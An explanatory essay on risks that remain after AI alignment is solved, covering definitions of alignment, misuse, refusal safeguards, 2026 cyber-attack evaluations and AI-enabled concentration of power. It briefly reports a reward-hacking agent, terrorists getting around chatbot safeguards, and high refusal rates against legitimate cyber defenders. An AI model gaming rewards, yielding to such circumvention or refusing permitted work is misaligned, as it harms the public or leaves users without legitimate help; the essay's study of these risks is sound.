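# Problems that would remain after AI alignment is solved: the arguments of 2018–2020

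## What would it mean to have solved alignment, and what does that leave open?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers or users intend. Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can produce a system that pursues something they never intended. The philosopher Iason Gabriel describes an agent that learned to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners by driving in circles, scoring very well but never finishing the race (Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*). A far more capable system with a wrong goal might do far more damage, up to human extinction, and much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI starts from this possibility.

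Between 2018 and 2020, a small group of researchers thought that advanced AI could still go very badly even if alignment were solved. An obedient AI serves the purposes of its controller, meaning the person, company or state whose instructions it follows, and those purposes may be cruel or merely selfish. Companies and states may race to deploy AI before their rivals do. The profits may go to very few people. Some of the researchers added that many AI systems, each following its own user's instructions, could together cause an outcome that no user wanted. Leftover problems are dangers like these, which remain even if alignment is solved.

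Many of the people who made these arguments worked on alignment or close to it. Paul Christiano was on OpenAI's safety team and was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford (Bergal 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*). Allan Dafoe worked at the institute's Centre for the Governance of AI. Jan Leike and Gabriel were at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory. Andrew Critch, of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a long report on AI and human survival with David Krueger, who had earlier co-written work with Leike.

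Dafoe's research agenda gives the quickest view of what worried them. AI governance, as he uses the term, is the study of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, names four sources of catastrophic risk:

1. Robust totalitarianism, in which lie detection, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors shift power from the public to its leaders.
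2. War between great powers, whether a state starts it to forestall a rival or stumbles into it.
3. Superhuman AI systems that are not fully aligned with human values.
4. Value erosion, in which competitors keep giving up things they care about in order to stay powerful.

Misalignment is one of the four catastrophes Dafoe lists, and he thought racing would make even that danger much greater, since safety work takes time and money. He didn't rank the four or assign them probabilities. He picked extreme risks partly because markets are less likely to deal with them and partly because his readers already cared about extreme stakes. Inequality and job losses appear in his abstract but not among the four.

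Dafoe also made a stronger claim than the others, that building the right institutions is plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition for dealing with all four. Presumably he meant that good institutions would also get the technical work done, or would delay deployment until it was done.

### Doing, trying and succeeding

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, DeepMind researchers Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave one of the most explicit statements of the technical problem, asking how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. A machine that learns by maximising reward can use the score in a game, but it has nothing suitable to maximise when the task is running a business. The researchers proposed collecting the user's feedback on what the agent does, training a separate model on that feedback until it captures what the user wants,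 and using this model to provide the reward.

An agent's policy is a rule that takes everything the agent has done and observed so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. A policy solves the alignment problem if the behaviour it produces accords with the user's intentions. This definition doesn't restrict who the user is or what the user intends. Leike and colleagues acknowledged this and considered only one agent and one user. They set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh one user against another and when an agent ought to disobey, "despite their obvious importance".

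Christiano (2018), *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, defines alignment by the AI's motive. An AI is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This property is now called intent alignment. The paper's model is a human assistant who is trying their best. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or buy apples for someone who prefers oranges, and still be aligned, because they were trying to give the operator what the operator wants. An aligned AI might even build an unaligned one by mistake.

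Christiano deliberately left out the problem of working out which thing is right. He thought broader definitions include subproblems that are much less urgent and probably call for quite different techniques. He admitted that his definition was extremely imprecise. It is unclear what it means for an AI system to have a motive, and we can't simply infer the motive from the training objective. For example, evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be a mistake to conclude that people are trying to maximise it. Christiano still repeated the definition in nearly the same words when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2021).

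In a 2020 essay that rates ten areas of AI research by their usefulness for human survival, Critch distinguished intent alignment, in which an AI tries to do what a person or institution wants, from impact alignment, in which it succeeds. DeepMind's definition, which concerns behaviour, is closer to impact alignment. The choice of definition affects which problems remain once alignment is solved. A well-meaning but incompetent AI is not impact aligned, but Christiano treats incompetence as a separate problem. Christiano (2019), *AI alignment landscape*, divides the task of making AI go well into three main branches: alignment, competence, and coping with the impacts of AI. Most of the leftover problems belong on the last branch, so Christiano, the best-known advocate of the narrow definition, already had a category for them.

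Some people use "alignment" in a much broader sense, to mean that AI technology as a whole is developed and used in ways that broadly accord with human values. Critch thought this was an important objective and wanted another name for it, perhaps "civilizational alignment". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which he wrote with Krueger, has a definition wide enough for either usage, since the values in question may belong to a person, an institution or all of humanity.

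### The dictator's general

In a later essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a dictator who gives command of his army to an AI general. As the dictator intended, the general invades a neighbouring country and seizes its territory. Carlsmith does not count the invasion as an AI going rogue. The general would be going rogue if it began to ignore the dictator's instructions or refused to give the army back.

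The AI general behaves as its user intends, so it meets the DeepMind definition. It is trying to do what its operator wants, so it also meets Christiano's, and because the invasion succeeds, it has impact alignment as well. Technical alignment has worked, and may even have made things worse, because a dictator could not have relied on a general with purposes of its own. On the broad usage, the general is badly misaligned, because a war of conquest conflicts with humanity's values as a whole.

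So under the broad usage, solving alignment would solve the problem of the dictator. I doubt this is much comfort, because the same work still has to be done as part of alignment.

Someone still has to bring about a world in which AI generals refuse such orders, even though a dictator would prefer obedient ones and may be able to build them. Someone also has to settle what humanity's values are where people disagree. These tasks are leftover problems on the narrow usage of "alignment" and unsolved parts of alignment on the broad one. Other problems are left over on both usages. For example, building one AI that respects humanity's values does not stop a rival laboratory from rushing out another that does not.

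Critch and Krueger's report defines misalignment differently. They call an AI prepotent if its effect on the Earth would be at least as great as humanity's has been and no group of humans could stop it. A prepotent AI counts as misaligned only if humanity cannot survive its deployment. By that definition, a prepotent AI that set up a permanent tyranny but kept its subjects alive would not be misaligned. They chose this threshold because their subject was survival, and they noted that another might suit other purposes.

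### Aligned with what?

Gabriel's paper is the fullest treatment from these years of the question that Leike and colleagues had set aside. He divides alignment into a technical part, how to encode values or principles in an artificial agent so that it reliably does what it ought to, and a normative part, which values or principles to encode. He also distinguishes two aims. The minimalist aim is to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoid unsafe outcomes, while the maximalist aim is to align it with the best scheme of values for a whole society or the world. An AI could meet the minimalist aim and still fall far short of what people truly want.

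Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that researchers can finish the technical part of alignment first and load in the values afterwards. The methods they choose now may limit which values anyone can load in later. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, produces systems that maximise a quantity over time. That suits moral theories that also maximise a quantity, such as utilitarianism, which tells people to bring about the greatest total happiness. Rights fit less easily, because a right forbids doing certain things to a person however large the total gain.

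Leike and colleagues had claimed the opposite for their own approach, saying that it was agnostic about ethics given enough feedback. Their short proof starts with the set of all courses of behaviour that avoid the problems in question. If the set is not empty, some reward function rewards only behaviour inside it, and an agent that is optimal for that function will stay inside it. It seems the set could be "all behaviour that violates no one's rights". But the proof shows only that a suitable reward function exists. It does not resolve Gabriel's worry about whether anyone could specify rights robustly and guarantee that a trained system respects them.

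He then goes through six things with which an AI could align.

| Target | What the AI does | Gabriel's main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Literal obedience can be ruinous: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means it to do | The intention may be irrational, misinformed or unethical |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows the user to prefer | Many sets of preferences fit the same behaviour; people want things that harm themselves or others; deprived people learn to want less |
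| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Reason and full information are compatible with any end, including cruel ones |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | Stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | It is unclear which values to use, and who has the right to choose them |

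Most of the alignment targets in this table would still allow the dictator to use AI for war. An AI that follows his instructions, intentions or preferences will fight his war, and informing the preferences does not help if he still wants conquest once he understands what it involves. An AI that serves his interests may also fight it, if victory would be good for him. Gabriel's hope for this target depends on the AI serving a group, because an AI that respects everyone's interests is less likely to hurt people. Even alignment with values gives no guarantee, since the definition allows the values to come from an individual. Ruling out the dictator requires deciding whose interests and values count, which is not an engineering decision. Learning values from human behaviour requires a similar decision, because somebody must choose whose behaviour to learn from.

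Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose principles for AI rather than trying to find the true moral theory and program it in. People hold different and reasonable beliefs about value, and building one doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone else. He considers three approaches. The first builds on human rights, which have support across many cultures, although there is more agreement about what nobody may do to a person than about what people are owed. The second borrows the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and looks for the principles people would choose if they did not know who they were. The third combines individual views by voting or some other procedure, but theorems going back to Kenneth Arrow show that every rule for combining individual rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness.

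Leike and Christiano treat misuse and unfair distribution as problems left over after alignment, but a broad conception can make solving them a condition of alignment itself. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil of ignorance would probably want AI to be safe against misuse as well as accidents. More tentatively, he suggests they might insist that it bring the greatest benefit to those who have least. On the strong version of that principle, an AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as value-aligned. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) made the same point in criticizing the field, observing that researchers had tended to work on aligning AI with a single human operator, while the choice of principles for everyone is a social and political matter.

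### Known, affordable, used by everyone

"Solved" is as ambiguous as "alignment". It can mean that somebody knows a method that works, that the method is cheap enough that builders have no reason to skip it, or that every builder uses it. None of this has happened yet, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) still treats alignment as an open class of problems whose structure needs clarifying.

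Solving alignment leaves the most problems open if it means only that a method is known. Carlsmith's definition is close to this meaning. He considers the problem solved once someone has built superintelligent AI agents, which are vastly better than humans at almost every cognitive task, and can safely draw on their main beneficial abilities, without humans having lost control to rogue AI. He stresses that this is far from enough. A rogue system from another laboratory may already be loose, or the careful builder may hold too small a share of the world's power to make a difference. If a method is merely known, all four of Dafoe's risks remain, including misalignment, because less careful builders can ignore the method.

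Whether developers ignore a method for aligning AI depends partly on how much it would slow them down or add to their expenses. A reference page on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of making an AI aligned compared with leaving it unaligned. It credits Christiano with distinguishing two responses, getting people to pay the tax and reducing it. If alignment adds six months to a project, a leading laboratory that is three months ahead cannot pay the tax and keep its lead. Leike and colleagues had this sort of pressure in mind when they required a solution to be economical, with no penalty in cost or performance.

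If the alignment tax fell to zero, the main commercial reason for building unaligned systems would disappear, but carelessness and malice would remain. Carlsmith imagines a doomsday cult that builds an AI to destroy the world. The AI does exactly what the cult intends, so the danger doesn't come from skipping alignment to save money. Removing the tax also wouldn't settle who controls AI or who profits from it, and rivals could keep racing for reasons unrelated to the tax.

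Universal use, in which no AI anywhere works against its operator, is the most demanding meaning of solved alignment and best isolates the problems that remain. It rules out Dafoe's misaligned systems but leaves his other three risks, along with misuse and the unequal division of the gains. Many aligned systems acting at once could also still cause harm, a possibility Critch and Krueger expected because any ability that lets one person delegate to one AI soon exists in many copies. Critch attributed about half of his motivation for the 2020 essay to the concern that progress on the case of one person and one AI would not be enough for human survival.

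Large numbers also make "everyone uses it" harder to achieve, because a method that almost always works could satisfy any single user and still leave a serious risk for the world. Critch calculated that if some operation involving AI happens a million times, being even 55 per cent sure that none of them goes catastrophically wrong requires being about 99.99994 per cent sure of each one. (If the failures are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9999994 to the power of a million, or about 0.55.)

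Aligned AI might help with the problems that remain. Carlsmith thinks solving the technical problem is not enough, but he wants it solved mainly because safe superintelligent systems could help with governance, coordination between rivals and hard ethical decisions. If he is right, the remaining problems would be easier after alignment than they look beforehand. But his definition of solving alignment requires only that some humans be able to obtain these benefits, and he accepts that a totalitarian regime could meet it while using its superintelligence mainly for bad ends.

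## What harm can people do with an AI that obeys them?

Carlsmith's dictator is an extreme case of misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately or unethically brings about with an AI that works as intended. A fraudster or a terrorist group could misuse an obedient AI too. The argument that misuse would outlast a solution to alignment runs as follows:

1. Technical alignment gets an AI to do what its controller intends, whatever that happens to be.
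2. Some controllers intend harm.
3. Many people who intend harm achieve little of it, because they lack the skill and cannot recruit enough helpers.
4. A capable, aligned AI would supply the skill and the labour, and it would not botch the job, desert or turn on its controller.
5. So people would still do harm with aligned AI, and some would do more than they could with an AI they couldn't rely on.

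People can misuse an AI before alignment is solved, because a system that mostly follows instructions can still be very useful to a criminal. Reliability matters more when the task is long and the person giving the orders can't check each step, as with the AI general. The claim about skill and helpers fits some crimes better than others. Someone who owns a gun but doesn't use it because he fears prison already has the skill he needs, so an AI would change little for him unless it made arrest less likely.

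### What the Oxford workshop expected

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reports the findings of a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford for specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It also presents further research by its 26 authors, who included Dafoe and Dario Amodei. Amodei was then at OpenAI and now runs one of its main rivals, Anthropic.

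They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They considered only technology that already existed in some early form or was plausible within five years. They excluded mass unemployment and races between developers. They also distinguished their subject from AI safety, which they took to be about unintended harm.

They expected AI to expand existing threats. A trained AI system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and copies of it can repeat the task many times. More people could therefore afford to carry out a given attack, and they could do it more often and against targets that had not been worth attacking before.

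AI would also make new attacks possible. Most people cannot imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, and no team of people could steer every drone in a large swarm, but software might do both. Other new attacks would exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that defenders use. For example, an attacker could alter a few pixels in the image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it.

Finally, Brundage and colleagues expected the typical attack to become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace. A fraudster has to choose between sending a crude message to many people and researching a few victims carefully. If an AI can do the research, he can send many people messages tailored to them. AI also distances attackers from their victims. An assassin who uses an autonomous weapon doesn't have to be present or look at the person it kills, and they thought this might make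 some people more willing to attack.

Solving alignment would prevent some of these attacks. A car that drives through an altered stop sign is no longer doing what its passenger wants, so a complete solution to alignment would remove the weakness, at least if alignment is defined in terms of behaviour. Alignment would not protect the fraudster's victims, because his AI does exactly what he wants.

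"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) sorts the threats into three domains. In digital security, it expects more numerous and more varied cyberattacks. In physical security, it expects attackers to have the advantage for a while, because consumer drones are cheap and defences against them are expensive. Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and forged video, and the main concern there is their use by authoritarian states. In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, a man posts angry complaints about corruption and orders materials for a protest sign. The next day a police officer comes for him at work, because a "predictive civil disruption system", working as the state intends, has flagged him as a threat.

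"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" made four mild recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of technology that has both harmful and harmless uses, such as computer security. More kinds of people should also take part in the discussion.

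As questions for further research, Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication, and whether companies could let customers use an AI system without handing over its technical details. They also suggested sharing risky results only with organisations that met certain standards. They did not expect secrecy to work completely, since a determined, well-funded attacker could obtain the code by espionage.

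They left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run. They thought the worst attacks were the least likely, because governments and large companies have the most to lose and would be the first to buy defences. Small firms, poor states and private individuals would have to hope that someone built protection into the products they already used.

Most of this concerns fairly modest tools, but the argument about alignment depends on more capable ones. Brundage and colleagues discussed these only in their conclusion, where they imagined highly capable systems that take little expertise to use and have a "just add your own goals" property. An aligned AI that accepts instructions from anyone would have this property.

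### If destruction became easy

Brundage and colleagues thought defence could hold in at least some areas. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technologies that might not allow a tolerable balance between attack and defence. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

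Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government that learned of this first might ban research in nuclear physics, but scientists in other countries would make the same discovery. It might confiscate glass, but pieces would remain scattered everywhere. Before long somebody would destroy a city, and others would do the same.

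The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

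People's motives vary, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 in a world of eight billion. The threat of punishment will not deter them, and Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He argues that this is because nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how many attackers a new technology would require before civilisation fell. Suppose the number required could lie anywhere in a range that spans four factors of ten, with each factor equally likely. Halving the residual shifts it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of one factor, so it would prevent disaster in about 0.3/4, or 7.5 per cent, of cases.

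Bostrom's leading example of a field that might contain a black ball is synthetic biology. He argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. AI matters to his argument because it can make a dangerous technology easier to use. He compares two things that a semi-skilled team of five might make in a year. If they make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they make a disease that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, since one success anywhere would be enough. An obedient AI that could do the work of four of the five people, or shorten the year to a month, would make both cases worse, and one person might then be able to make the disease.

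If such a technology appeared, Bostrom thought, states would need to be able to catch people while they were still preparing an attack. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers investigate whatever looks suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. He deliberately wrote very little about the drawbacks, including the risk that the people running the system could use it to keep themselves in power.

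The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that many people in technology believed small groups were becoming able to do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking, but that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He also warned against basing policy on extreme but very unlikely scenarios. Bostrom's hypothesis could still be true without such a trend, since a black ball might arrive with no trend beforehand. But Hanson's objection is fair against anyone who treats the hypothesis as evidence that the danger is already growing.

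### Customers, thieves and owners

The options for dealing with misuse depend a good deal on who is misusing the model. A customer normally sends requests over the internet to a model running on the developer's computers, so the developer can see them. A thief who has copied the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it in private. Some developers publish their weights, which lets anyone do this legally. The developer, or a state that builds or takes over a model, also controls how the model is trained.

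| Safeguard | Customer | Thief, or anyone using published weights | Developer or state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Helps, unless the customer hides the purpose or finds a way round | Can retrain the model to comply | Can leave this training out |
| Filters and monitoring on the developer's computers | Can block a request or close the account | No effect, because the model runs elsewhere | Can switch them off |
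| Checking who customers are before giving them riskier abilities | Keeps out people who fail the check | No effect | No effect |
| Guarding the weights | Prevents a customer from becoming a thief | Makes theft harder, but does nothing once a copy is out | No effect on the rightful owner |
| Law and outside inspection | Can punish afterwards | Hard to enforce across borders | The main check on a company, and a weak one on a state that controls its own courts |

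Most of the safeguards that AI companies can build restrain their customers. A company can also protect its model weights from theft, but almost all restraints on the company itself have to come from outside.

### Could the model simply refuse?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discussed misuse at length in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He was especially worried about autonomous weapons, because an attacker could launch a million of them without needing a million soldiers. Russell proposed making AI safe by building a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. Russell saw that a machine that served only its owner's preferences would harm other people whenever that helped the owner. In one of his examples, an assistant delays another person's plane so that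 its owner can make it to an anniversary dinner. He therefore wanted machines to give weight to everyone's preferences.

A machine like that would make a poor weapon, but Russell recognised that a villain has no reason to choose it over one that simply obeys.

AI companies have adopted a rougher version of the same idea, and train their models to refuse requests that look harmful. The main reply to the argument from misuse is that a capable, aligned AI can be trained this way, and so won't help just anyone who asks. A model that refuses to help a terrorist because its developer wants it to is still aligned in Christiano's sense, since the operator in his definition can be the company that trained the model rather than the customer typing the request.

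Refusal depends on alignment, because a model that a customer tricks into giving forbidden help has failed to do what its developer intended. Better alignment methods should make such failures rarer, but they still happen too often. The news site The Decoder cites a study that found terrorist groups were getting around the safeguards on commercial chatbots to plan attacks. If alignment were solved, developers could probably prevent much of this, and the five-step argument overstates the problem because it assumes every user is the controller.

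Even a perfectly aligned model would have trouble with requests that are innocent from one person and criminal from another. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of software that looks for weaknesses in other software, which is useful both to a network's owner and to someone breaking into it. The model cannot always distinguish the two, and refusing both leaves the owner less well defended. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates. OpenAI responded by offering a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to defenders it had vetted. This is close to the selective sharing that Brundage and colleagues had suggested in 2018, and it requires judging the customer as well as the request.

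Refusal is a much weaker safeguard once a model's weights have been stolen or published. Whoever holds the weights can train the model further until it complies, and a reliable alignment method would help with this, since a thief could use it to align the model with himself. Filters and monitoring aren't part of the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. According to The Decoder, models with published weights now match the hacking performance that the best closed models had four months earlier, at a fraction of the cost. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025. AISI cautioned that the newer finding does not predict whether open models will also reproduce the large jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026. If they do, a safeguard that restrains only a developer's customers will protect the public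 for a matter of months, though AISI considers even that useful time for defenders to prepare.

Theft could eliminate the delay, and developers take the possibility seriously. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model, partly to improve the security of its weights.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and on how they test them. This is encouraging if the developers are careful, but it also means that refusal training offers no protection when the developers themselves intend harm. A company that wanted to manipulate an election, or an army that wanted help planning an unjust war, would train its model to cooperate,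 so the argument from misuse applies in full to such developers.

### The forecasts and the evidence of 2026

In early 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, though security researchers had built demonstrations. At a hacking conference, 62 per cent of survey respondents expected attackers to start using AI within a year. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest between automated hacking programs, and the winner then did poorly against human experts. Brundage and colleagues expected software to overtake people at hacking eventually, "though perhaps not for some time".

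Since then AISI has tested whether models can break into simulated company networks by themselves. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never had. According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

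Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. It also lists reasons for caution: no security team was watching the simulated network, an error in the setup gave the model a head start, and AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Because ordinary customers would face those safeguards, the result is weak evidence of what they could do with the model. It is better evidence of what someone who stole the model, a hostile state or OpenAI itself could do, since the safeguards would not stop them.

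The security firm Irregular ran its own tests on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and on easy ones from 14 to 63 per cent. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category.

Progress has also been faster than the people measuring it expected. AISI estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that leading models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. Over a year, the length would grow about 2.8 times at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. Hanson had asked for a data series,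 and this is one, but it measures what models can do in tests, not how much damage people have done with them. Without waiting for figures on damage, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations after the December result to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

The 2018 forecast was right about the direction of change in hacking, since attacks that once needed skilled labour now need much less of it, at least against simulated networks with no active defenders. These tests have no bearing on the forecast's predictions about drones or propaganda. OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" hacking ability has come to resemble the "just add your own goals" property. A model can meet it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level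 desired goal". OpenAI found that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra while the model was still unreleased, and Axios reported that the company delayed the release.

Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced, so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is to last until the company's filters against misuse improve. Those filters screen customers' requests and the model's responses, so the company would need them even if its models never pursued a purpose of their own. A leading developer has treated misuse as a sufficient reason to hold back a product, eight years after its chief executive put his name to the Oxford forecasts. But the pause is voluntary, covers only one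 company's models, and doesn't limit what Anthropic could do with the models it keeps.

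## Could aligned AI let a few people hold power over everyone else?

A company or government that kept a powerful, obedient AI for itself could use it to take control of a country, or to make sure nobody else ever did. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler would no longer need their consent.

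Researchers also argued that power might become concentrated without a coup, because organisations staffed by aligned AI could grow much larger than those staffed by people.

### What a ruler needs from other people

According to Dafoe's agenda, how equally people share control of wealth helps to determine how liberal and democratic a government is, as do technologies for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. Dafoe thought advances in the first three technologies could shift power towards the state.

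A police force can watch only so many suspects if people have to read the letters and listen to the calls. Dafoe thought that ordinary use of digital systems would plausibly soon reveal enough about a person's behaviour, intentions and psychology to make surveillance cheap. The data would come from search queries, emails, location signals and face recognition. It would also show who knows whom, so a state could find and disrupt the groups working against it.

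AI might also make persuasion easier and more effective. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagined the extreme case of a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything unless they had a similarly powerful AI to help them. Much of law and morality relies on consent to protect people, since many things that are wrong to do to someone without their consent are acceptable with it. A super-persuader would weaken that protection. They suggested that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" had approved the deal.

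Dafoe pointed out that a dictator could use autonomous weapons to repress people without the consent of military officers and personnel. The need for that consent has historically been one check on leaders. Bostrom and colleagues argued that automated security and surveillance could also let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite. Its members could then keep more of the country's output for themselves and control citizens in finer detail.

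These mechanisms help explain why Dafoe called the result *robust* totalitarianism. Past dictators had to fear uprisings, mutinies and plots by their own officials. Surveillance would make plots harder to organise, persuasion would leave fewer people wanting to join them, and autonomous weapons could defeat those who still joined. Democracies would be at risk too, because an elected leader who no longer needed the public's cooperation could dismantle them from inside. In 2020 Dafoe described global totalitarianism as the extreme case and warned that it could lock in bad values permanently. That would make it an existential risk even if everyone survived.

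Some of the ways a few people could hold power over everyone else require no progress on alignment. 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* lists universal surveillance among the risks that Dafoe thought could emerge even if AI technology stopped advancing and people only added more data, sensors and computing power.

Alignment matters more for the weapons because, as with Carlsmith's AI general, a dictator could not rely on machines with their own goals. Even with aligned machines, he would need people to build and repair them. He could do without the public entirely only if AI and robots did most of the country's work.

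Dafoe considered questions about domestic politics less relevant if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, arrived within ten years. Presumably he thought slow changes in how countries are governed would not have time to matter. This makes sense for gradual changes, but not for a sudden seizure of power. A small group with sole use of a very capable AI would not need gradual change to take power, and if AGI arrived early, everyone else would have less time to prepare.

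### Why organisations stop growing

Companies often become more efficient as they grow, because they can spread fixed costs, such as research, over more sales, and because some products become more useful as more people adopt them. Yet no company has taken over the whole economy. Wei Dai attributed this to the cost of coordinating people, which rises faster than the number of people (*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, 2019). Employees have their own aims, so a company has to monitor them and can't simply trust the information they give.

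An example shows how this limits a company's size. Suppose each worker adds 100 units of output, and friction between each pair of workers reduces output by 1 unit. The hundredth worker forms 99 new pairs, for a net gain of 1 unit. The 101st adds nothing on balance, and anyone hired after that reduces output. If friction fell to a hundredth of a unit per pair, the company could profitably grow to about 10,000 workers. If it fell to zero, the company in this example could grow without limit.

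Wei Dai argued that aligned AGI would remove most of this friction. If every worker is an AGI aligned with the chief executive, none has a private interest in hiding mistakes or exaggerating a project's cost. Each copy only has to try to do what the same person wants, which doesn't require an unusual design.

Mergers between monopolies would also become more attractive. A steel monopoly normally charges a car monopoly more than the steel costs to make, so some cars worth building never get built. A merged company could supply its car division with steel at cost. Considering efficiency alone, Wei Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything.

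He thought some governments might foresee this. A government could nationalise everything productive and place it under one AGI, perhaps aligned with a supreme leader or a small group. Its country would then outcompete any other that refused to do the same and had no offsetting advantage.

In the comments, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, questioned several steps of the argument. In his experience, large companies struggled more because their plans were too big and complicated for any employee to understand than because employees had different aims, and perfectly loyal workers might have the same trouble. Wei Dai answered that a huge company could run its divisions almost as separate businesses and step in only where coordination was worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims were the larger problem. Wei Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had told him that even people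 with identical values can coordinate badly.

Shah also expected competition law to keep companies from growing too powerful. Wei Dai replied that countries restrain monopolies partly because monopolies make their economies less efficient, and that this incentive would reverse if giant companies became more efficient than smaller ones. But he conceded that voters also fear concentrated power for its own sake, and that this fear would remain.

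Shah and Wei Dai disagreed most about whether countries would have to centralise to keep up. Shah asked what countries compete over, since a country with a less efficient economy doesn't vanish. He agreed that military competition would create pressure to centralise, but without it he expected governments to compete mainly at pleasing voters. Wei Dai pointed out that many people in the West had favoured central planning when it looked as though the Soviet economy might outperform theirs. He admitted that this was also a warning against predicting the future from economic theory, as he was doing.

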